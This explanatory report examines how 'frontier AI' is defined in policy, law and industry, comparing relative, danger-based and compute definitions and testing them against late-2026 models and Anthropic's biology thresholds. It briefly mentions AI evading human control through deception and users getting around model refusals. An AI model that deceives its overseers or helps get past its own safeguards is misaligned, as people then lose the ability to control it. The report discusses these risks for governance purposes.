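# Frontier AI and cutting-edge AI: what the terms mean in public safety debate and which systems they cover

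## Where the terms come from and what they are used for

Governments, companies and researchers use "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced general-purpose AI when they single it out for safety rules. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and answering questions, while a narrow system does one. "Cutting-edge AI" is an everyday phrase for whatever AI is most advanced at the time, and it does not imply danger. People often treat the two terms as synonyms. They also disagree about what "frontier AI" means, and which models count depends on the definition used.

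When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was among the best models in the world, and few people would have disputed calling it a frontier model. It is not close to the best models of late 2026, so it no longer qualifies if "frontier" means the leading models of the day. The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier", but its nearest equivalent depends largely on how much computation was used to train a model. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the research group Epoch AI counted GPT-4 as the earliest publicly disclosed model to reach the EU's threshold. The amount of computation used to train GPT-4 is fixed, so the model stays above that threshold even as better models appear.

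Conversely, some models that pushed the frontier in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law, which reserves the term for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year did not exceed this threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the disclosure, and a commenter there quoted Anthropic's clarification that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The commenter guessed that those include several of the Claude Opus models, and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold.

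The category exists mainly because the rules in question are too heavy for most software, such as spam filters. According to Rijo, developers of frontier models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and in California large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on workshops that two Washington think tanks held in the summer of 2023, Toner and Fist noted that large, cutting-edge systems are a small fraction of the AI in use and that regulators would need a way to target them. They also warned that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly come from less advanced systems, so a regulator who looked only at the frontier would miss most of these harms.

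*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out what became the standard case for special treatment of the most capable general models. It gave three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and testers can overlook them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards.

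### Models, compute and the stages of training

Most definitions of frontier AI start from the foundation model, a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models, which learn mainly from text, are the best-known kind. Foundation models need not be powerful, and many are small, so the definitions add a phrase such as "highly capable".

A model is only part of what a person uses. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found the boundary between "model" and "system" inconsistent. They propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and "system" the model plus everything around it, including the interface. A Chinese court had to draw this line in a case over obscene material from an application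 called AlienChat, and it faulted the developer of the system, not the underlying model. Legal definitions of frontier AI mostly attach to models, though the harm that worries legislators often depends on the rest of the system too.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, starting with random predictions and improving by learning from its errors. According to the UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI*, pre-training took the vast majority of the computing and produced most of a model's core abilities. Post-training, which is everything after that, consists of further training on smaller, carefully chosen material and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement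 learning at Anthropic teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and behave as helpful and honest assistants. A measure taken at the end of pre-training leaves out this later training. California's definition and Anthropic's figure for its 2026 models both count the computing from both stages, so a difference in accounting does not explain why those models fall below the state's threshold.

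Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have decimal places. The two figures that matter most in law are 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre with 25,000 such chips would need 46 days, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at full speed.

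The spelling "FLOPS", with a capital S, can mislead because it often stands for operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed. The British discussion paper's glossary defines it that way. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, so a developer can reach them with slower chips by training for longer.

### How "frontier AI" entered policy

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policy debate, and in the early examples given here "frontier" meant little more than "leading". Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched for its origin in the Oxford English Dictionary and databases of news and academic articles. The dictionary had no entry for the phrase, but it defined the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology", with a 1955 example about guided missiles. Nerlich found the first uses of the phrase around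 2018, several of them in Chinese news sources, and their tone was neutral. China's science minister spoke of training experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and a trade magazine applied the phrase to research on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. In April 2018 an American technology investor, Turck (2018), published *Frontier AI*, a survey of how close researchers were to human-level general intelligence.

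The companies used the term more specifically. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed access to "frontier" systems (the quotation marks are Anthropic's), because some dangers might arise only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. The argument was about where to do research and included no legal test for which systems count as frontier.

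Anderljung and colleagues came closer to a test on 6 July 2023, when they defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They conceded that this wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, as described in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). The privacy professionals' association IAPP quoted the Forum's definition in *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*. That definition covered models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models" and did not mention danger.

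The British government then used both meanings. In April 2023 it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Nerlich reports that in September it explained that it had renamed the taskforce to reflect its focus on "Frontier AI". Its description of that focus, which included severe threats to public safety, was very close to the wording of Anderljung and colleagues. The AI Safety Summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Officials wrote that they had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", which is accurate and may explain how both meanings came into use.

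The summit also prompted an argument over who coined the term. On 16 October, after the government announced the agenda, Jack Stilgoe, a British advocate of responsible AI, complained on Twitter that ministers had let the AI industry set the agenda, and he credited OpenAI with coining "Frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked him for the source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, which was written mostly by people outside OpenAI, and he understood the phrase to be older than the paper.

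Nerlich's search supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the age of the phrase. Stilgoe has slightly more support on its definition. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) had 24 authors, four of whom gave OpenAI as an affiliation, including two of the six lead authors. OpenAI also put the paper on its own website the same day. But the first-named author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and rival companies. OpenAI helped to define and spread the term, but nothing in this record suggests that the company coined it. Stilgoe's larger complaint, that the term serves the industry's interests, does not depend on who used it first.

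### Dangerous is not the same as newest

Official documents and legal commentary encouraged people to conflate "frontier" and "cutting-edge". The glossary for the Bletchley summit described frontier AI as "at the cutting edge of technological advancement". The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), summarized the government's definition as "cutting edge foundation models". Maas (2023), in *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions, observed that writers also often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

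In the autumn of 2023 this did little harm, because the models that worried people were the newest ones, but it causes trouble over time. Suppose a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It can still do so after a better model appears and it is no longer at the cutting edge. It may even become a bigger problem, since models that have fallen behind are usually available to more people, and to a wider range of people. A new model can also be that dangerous without ever having been among the most capable.

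In 2023, Toner and Fist, who worked on AI governance, distinguished two meanings of "frontier": models that push the limits of what AI can do, and models above some level of risk. They noted that the risk-based meaning departs from ordinary usage because it would, over the years, include models far behind the best. The plan for the Bletchley summit had the opposite weakness. It excluded "sub-frontier foundation models", which, read literally, means any general-purpose model that others have overtaken, whatever it can do.

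A model can also be the newest without being dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues judged in July 2023 that the foundation models then in use, including the best ones available to the public, did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They included "could" in their definition because they wanted precautions to begin before anyone had shown a model to be dangerous.

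The two terms also differ on narrow systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was cutting-edge AI by any ordinary standard, but the British discussion paper left it out because it cannot perform a wide variety of tasks. Anderljung and colleagues cite a more troubling case, in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and it identified over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Their definition of frontier AI excludes that system too. They preferred to leave such tools to more targeted laws, which is reasonable as long as those laws are passed.

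### The names in law

Legislators and officials have given several names to roughly the same group of models:

- Dual-use foundation model: President Biden's term, in his executive order on AI of October 2023, for foundation models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- General-purpose AI model with systemic risk: the EU AI Act's term, which the Act presumes to fit any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
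- Covered model: the term in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.
- Frontier model: the term in two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for foundation models above 10^26 FLOP.

Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might not read an undefined "frontier AI" as specialists do. A precise definition, however, can become outdated as the technology changes. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, when the government set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

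There are now four main kinds of definition of "frontier AI". A relative definition compares a model with the best models at a given date. A danger-based definition covers any model that could cause severe harm, however it ranks. A compute threshold instead depends on the amount of computation used, which a developer can calculate. A developer-based definition depends on the revenue or spending of the company that builds the models, rather than on any individual model. Some critics reject the category altogether because they think it directs attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that AI systems already cause.

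## Frontier as close to the best models of the day

Relative definitions are the closest to ordinary usage: a model is frontier AI while it is among the best and stops being so once enough others have passed it. One reason to base safety rules on such a definition is that little is known about a new model. The UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit reported that average performance across many tasks rises fairly predictably with more computing and data, but that nobody could reliably forecast which specific abilities a larger model would gain. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the most capable systems are, other things being equal, the least understood because they are new. Customers, researchers and criminals have had a year to try things with a model that has been on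 sale that long. Brundage and colleagues also expect lessons from the leading systems to help with weaker models that later pose the same risks.

Unlike the old American export limit on computers, a rule tied to the best models also keeps the group small without needing amendment when better models appear. They appear often. By September 2026, Meta had released four versions of its Muse Spark model in five months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Models that fall behind drop out of the group, which spares their developers from duties meant for the leaders. The rule also compares models by ability, which Brundage and colleagues consider more closely related to risk than computing power or research spending.

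### Four wordings

Relative definitions differ in which models they use for comparison and how far behind them a model may fall. The UK government's text for the 2023 summit allowed no lag, covering general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today's" refers to October 2023, the bar stays at the level of GPT-4, which still qualifies. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, GPT-4 stopped qualifying long ago. Officials probably intended a moving date, since they added that they were working to identify where the frontier was and where it might advance.

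The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, has loosened its original definition, which covered only models better than any in existence. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged on a range of conventional benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wanted a wider definition than "state of the art" so that more organisations could contribute to its work. It also uses the definition to decide who may join. Under the criteria in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

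Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best on a wide range of general benchmarks. They say this is similar to the Forum's definition, and that the main difference is that theirs includes systems. Including systems can change how models rank. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the AI testing company Artificial Analysis reports that Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same score on its general index. When each ran inside its maker's own coding program, Ember scored 46 on a separate coding index and Haiku scored 37. A smaller difference between the definitions is that a model that only equals the best of a year ago meets Brundage and colleagues' definition but not the Forum's.

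The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models. Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models on record (European Commission, *Article 3*). Developers of models with such capabilities have extra duties, and the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission wrote that it expects the level that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase.

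The British and European wordings are almost the same, but in the EU an official body applies the test. It compares the model with its rivals at the time of the developer's notification and expects a developer who disputes the presumption to supply the evidence. Neither text specifies how many models count as "most advanced", and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission keeps broad leeway on that point.

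### Which models of late 2026 qualify

The Forum's rule and the auditing paper's rule are precise enough to try out, here using 5 December 2026 as the date and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, as the measure. Version 4.0 of the index appeared in January 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on that version with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

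The best score of December 2025 was therefore 50. But GPT-5.2 was released on 11 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2* page, so it was a few days short of twelve months old on 5 December 2026. The model to compare against is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A newer model has to beat Opus 4.5 to meet the Forum's rule and at least match it to meet the auditing paper's.

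In October 2026, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index with new and harder tests, and its scores are not comparable with scores on version 4.0. Comparing Meta's models across versions, for example, would be misleading. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on an older version in early September, while Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October as one of its most capable models, scored 44 on version 5.

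The leading models' scores on version 5 are enough to show that they are ahead of everything from 2025. When version 5 launched, only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, scored above 55. Five models in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) now score above 55, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place.

| Model | Score on version 5 | Frontier AI under the two 12-month rules? |
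|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Probably |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | Probably |
| Muse Ember | 36 | Uncertain |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | Uncertain |

Muse Wonder probably passes. Meta's other model, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third in September, behind only two Claude models from 2026, so it had already overtaken Opus 4.5. If Muse Wonder is the stronger of the two, it has too. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores slightly higher than Muse Wonder on the same tests. Artificial Analysis lists it among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released the parameters when version 5 launched. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for models whose developers keep the parameters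 private, so even if Kimi K3.1 Pro passed, most of their proposals would not apply to it once its parameters were public.

Muse Ember is hard to classify. Its score of 36 is below Opus 4.5's 49, but that doesn't rule it out because the two scores come from different tests. Its status depends on how Opus 4.5 would score on version 5. If Opus 4.5 would score 36, Ember meets the auditing paper's rule but not the Forum's; if it would score less, Ember meets both. Either result would require the top score on version 5's tests to have risen by at least 29 points in a year. The gap between Muse Spark's 62 and Muse Wonder's 44 makes this plausible, since it suggests that version 5 is much harder. This is weak evidence, though, because the new tests lowered some models' scores far more than others'. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on version 5, while the best open-weight model had been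 only 3 points behind on version 4.3.

A rule with a twelve-month lag needs a scale that stays the same for longer than twelve months. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index for this purpose alongside version 5, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks to compare models over time. Even on such a scale, models with close scores are hard to rank. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, scores 149, with an error range of roughly 146 to 155. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model from August 2025, scores 141, and the top of its range just overlaps the bottom of the newer model's.

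Meta uses "frontier" in another sense for Muse Ember. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) places it on the "efficiency frontier" because no model scored higher for less money per task. A model can meet this standard while scoring 29 points less than the leader. Price still matters for safety, because someone with a fixed budget could run Ember, which costs $0.14 per task on the index, about fifty times as often as Muse Wonder, which costs $6.95.

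### Overtaken but unchanged

On 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still counts as frontier AI. The Forum's rule compares a model with all other models that have been out for a year, and Opus 4.5 scored higher than all of those on version 4.0 of the index. On 11 December, GPT-5.2, which scored one point higher, has been out for a year, so Opus 4.5 stops counting as frontier AI, although the model and any harm it could help someone do are unchanged. The auditing paper's rule excludes it at about the same time.

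The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 lost the lead to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so GPT-5.2 will also leave the category in February 2027.

A supporter of relative definitions could reply that by then people understand the model, have had a year to prepare, and can use better models to defend themselves. This reply is good where the danger can be fixed, as when engineers repair a software flaw that a model can exploit, but weak where there is no quick remedy, as with instructions for making a pathogen. It also depends on the model staying the same. The British discussion paper listed ways of making a finished model more capable, including better prompts, better tools, further training on good data, and software that lets it plan and act in steps. These improvements need little computing,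 so many people could afford them. An overtaken model may be more dangerous in its second year than in its first, and it may still have abilities that nobody has noticed.

The wording of the EU's law adds to the problem. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If only the best models can do some dangerous thing at first, but ordinary models can do it two years later, a developer could argue that the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, and therefore not systemic, even though more models now pose it.

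In practice, the European Commission can work around this. The classification procedure in its guidelines has no step that removes a model because others have surpassed it. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models, and the developer can request a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons. In its Q&A on the Act, the Commission acknowledged that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach or the software built around them. These powers make the European scheme safer than its definition alone would, but they do so by considering what a model can do or how many people it affects rather than how it ranks against other models.

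Brundage and colleagues accept that any threshold will miss some dangerous systems and burden some harmless ones, and that people will disagree about which error is worse. They want auditors to examine whole companies, which would help with some overtaken models. Audits would presumably still cover the older models of a leading company, but not the models of a company that has fallen behind.

They also discuss systems that were never near the top, such as one trained on specialised data that is dangerous in a single field but scores poorly on general benchmarks. They propose adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a system meeting any one of them would be covered. This seems right, but the added thresholds measure danger rather than how close a system is to the best models of the day.

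### When the pace of progress changes

The number of models that pass a twelve-month rule depends on how fast the best ones improve, even if the capabilities of the models being judged stay the same. With the scores in the table, a 10-point rise in the top score over the past year would put the bar at 55, and five of the nine models would pass. A 2-point rise would put the bar at 63, and only Claude Fable 5.2 would pass. A 30-point rise would put it at 35, and all nine would pass.

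Brundage and colleagues concede that very few systems would be in scope if general capability scores stopped rising quickly, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. But a slowdown does not make the second-best model any safer. After a sudden jump in capability, models far behind the new leader would still count as frontier AI for another year, because the bar would reflect the time before the jump.

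If AI progress stopped completely, the Forum's rule could mean that no model counted as frontier. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for first place in December 2025, with 73 points on the version of the index then in use. If progress had stopped there, neither would have outperformed the other a year later, so no model would have met the Forum's rule, though both would have met the auditing paper's.

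In the auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues reply that anyone who writes such a threshold into a requirement should keep the ability to change it, and that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the original advantage, that nobody would have to keep adjusting the rule. They also say that the choice of threshold makes little difference to their basic proposal. This is fair in a paper about how to conduct audits, but it would not reassure a company trying to work out whether a law applied to it.

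### Unreleased models and the choice of tests

Unreleased models create further uncertainty. Under the Forum's rule, an unreleased model can be frontier AI, but it does not raise the standard for other models until it has been widely deployed for a year. The strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 was available only to Meta's partners when it ranked third in September, so it qualified as frontier AI before its year of wide deployment had begun.

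Brundage and colleagues refer only to the "state-of-the-art". If that includes private models, their standard is higher than the Forum's, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. For example, Epoch AI's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, as unreleased and gives no score for it. The EU's Act is clearer because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory's best private model therefore presumably does not count in the comparison.

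The choice of benchmark alone can decide a borderline case. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36 overall, but they differ on the index's two coding tests. Ember scores 41% to Haiku's 33% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 27% to Haiku's 35% on FrontierCode 2.0. On a test of factual knowledge, Ember answers 21% of questions correctly and Haiku 35%. The order of the best models of late 2025 also depends on the version of the index. Gemini 3 Pro shared first place on the version in use that December, but a month later, on version 4.0, it was behind Opus 4.5. On the older version, Gemini 3 Pro would have set the bar for 5 December 2026. Scores also vary with a model's settings. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

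The Forum's wording doesn't specify the "range" of benchmarks and allows high-risk assessments as an alternative, so a company could often find some test on which its model qualifies. This does little harm in a membership rule, but under a law with the same wording, companies would have an incentive to look for tests on which their models fell short.

A relative definition spares legislators from revising a number, but someone has to keep replacing the tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because models had saturated it. When every good model scores close to the maximum, last year's models look as capable as this year's, and a relative rule no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis is a private company, and it weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. In the EU, the Commission can add benchmarks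 and adjust thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

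## Frontier as dangerous: models that could cause severe harm

A danger-based definition still counts a model as frontier after newer models overtake it, for as long as someone could do serious harm with it. The best-known version is the July 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues, which covers very capable foundation models if they "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, enabling catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

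The argument for this approach is that legislators want special rules for these models because of the harm they might do, so the definition should refer to that harm rather than to something that tends to accompany it, such as a high benchmark score. Anderljung and colleagues chose their wording to keep regulation tied to public safety. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how American law could define the term, adds that a definition based on risk could leave out highly capable models that are demonstrably safe. It also argues that a definition based on capabilities would hold up better than a compute figure as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. This approach also avoids a problem with the twelve-month rules, under which the category grows or shrinks with the pace of progress.

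### "Could", "sufficient" and "severe"

The word "could" covers models whose abilities nobody has tested yet and models that someone might make dangerous later. For example, a foundation model counts if further training could give it a severely harmful ability in a single field. Taken literally, that might include almost any large model. The paper's appendix narrows the group to models where there is "good reason to believe" they could have such capabilities. Although the definition is based on danger, the main text suggests looking for these models among those that advance the state of the art, and Anderljung and colleagues thought regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify.

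They did not know where to draw the line for "sufficient". They considered having an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it over time, but worried that the list would keep growing and overburden developers. They therefore suggested that legislators tell the regulator what to weigh, such as how much harm a model would add beyond what people could do without it, and how likely that added harm would be.

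That addition is hard to measure. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that it is unclear whether to compare against a world without today's AI systems or one that already contains them. If companies also included the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

What counts as "severe" is partly a political choice. Anderljung and colleagues meant significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, include harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in values. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of particular capabilities, but they widened it after workshops and policy developments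 convinced them that the most likely harms would build up gradually as organisations adopt AI in critical fields.

That may well be right about where harm will come from, but it makes "severe" less useful for identifying frontier models. A mediocre model can discriminate against many people if enough employers use it to screen job applicants. If harms of that kind count, the category includes most widely used AI, and legislators would still need another way to decide which models face the strictest rules.

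Loose wording does have advantages. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) find that broad principles adapt better to change than specific rules, but give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. They recommend starting mainly with principles, partly because they assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable when deciding what a large laboratory must do, but less so when deciding whether a law applies at all, because the companies in doubt will often be smaller ones with fewer lawyers.

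### The American definition of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included a danger-based definition three months after Anderljung and colleagues published theirs. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

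The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. These closely match the earlier list, which also included disinformation.

The order's wording was more precise than Anderljung and colleagues' about what a model "could" do. It covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance, and "easily" rules out changes that would take a laboratory months. It also applied regardless of safeguards, so a model that refused every request about weapons would still count if it had the underlying ability. This makes sense because users often find ways around refusals, and anyone who steals a model may be able to remove them.

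But a company could not tell from this definition whether it had to report to the government, because the definition did not specify what counted as a "high level" of performance or which test to use. The order left the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and used a figure for training compute in the meantime.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies have tried to define danger precisely enough to act on. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, at which a developer has to take additional safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm,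 such as a maximum amount by which releasing a model may raise the chance of a biological attack in the next year.

Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Even in these fields, people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

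A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about than a capability threshold, because a capability does harm only if somebody uses it and nothing stops them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability threshold treats them alike, but an estimate of risk would have to consider the safeguards, the users and what those users want.

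In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Such incidents provide evidence about how likely harm is, which testing the model alone cannot provide.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents from which to calculate probabilities. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. A company that must keep its risk estimate below a limit also has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using rough risk estimates to set capability thresholds, then testing models against those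 thresholds.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 sets out two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

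Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed either threshold. Its evidence includes automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and other third-party assessments. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that the model does not reach CB-2. In November, it also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, does not reach CB-2.

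Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it applies the safeguards anyway. It did much the same in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of the lower level, according to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

An uncertain result puts a model over the lower threshold but not over the higher one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. There may be good reasons for this difference, since broader restrictions also hinder legitimate biologists, and Anthropic has already placed some of those restrictions on Opus 5.5. Still, it is a decision about how much risk to accept, which a test score cannot settle.

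The results for Mythos 5.2 show how much judgment is involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

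Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the line, but asked what higher number would have put it over. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could emphasise either the fifteen days, which sounds like a lot of help, or the 3 out of 10, which sounds like a failure. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden change before it happened.

Anthropic can also rewrite the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" before Anthropic adopted the wording about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The newer wording looks harder to satisfy, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without replacing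 any of them. It is also more specific, so outsiders can more easily dispute it. If legislators wrote "severe risk" into law and let companies interpret it, they would be relying on decisions like these.

### When rank and danger separate

Models with similar general ability can differ in how dangerous they are. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, but substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and Mowshowitz's earlier post *Claude Opus 5* attributes its weakness in cyberattack and biology partly to a decision to avoid relevant training. A capability threshold for cyberattacks could easily fall between these two models, even though a general benchmark would place them close together.

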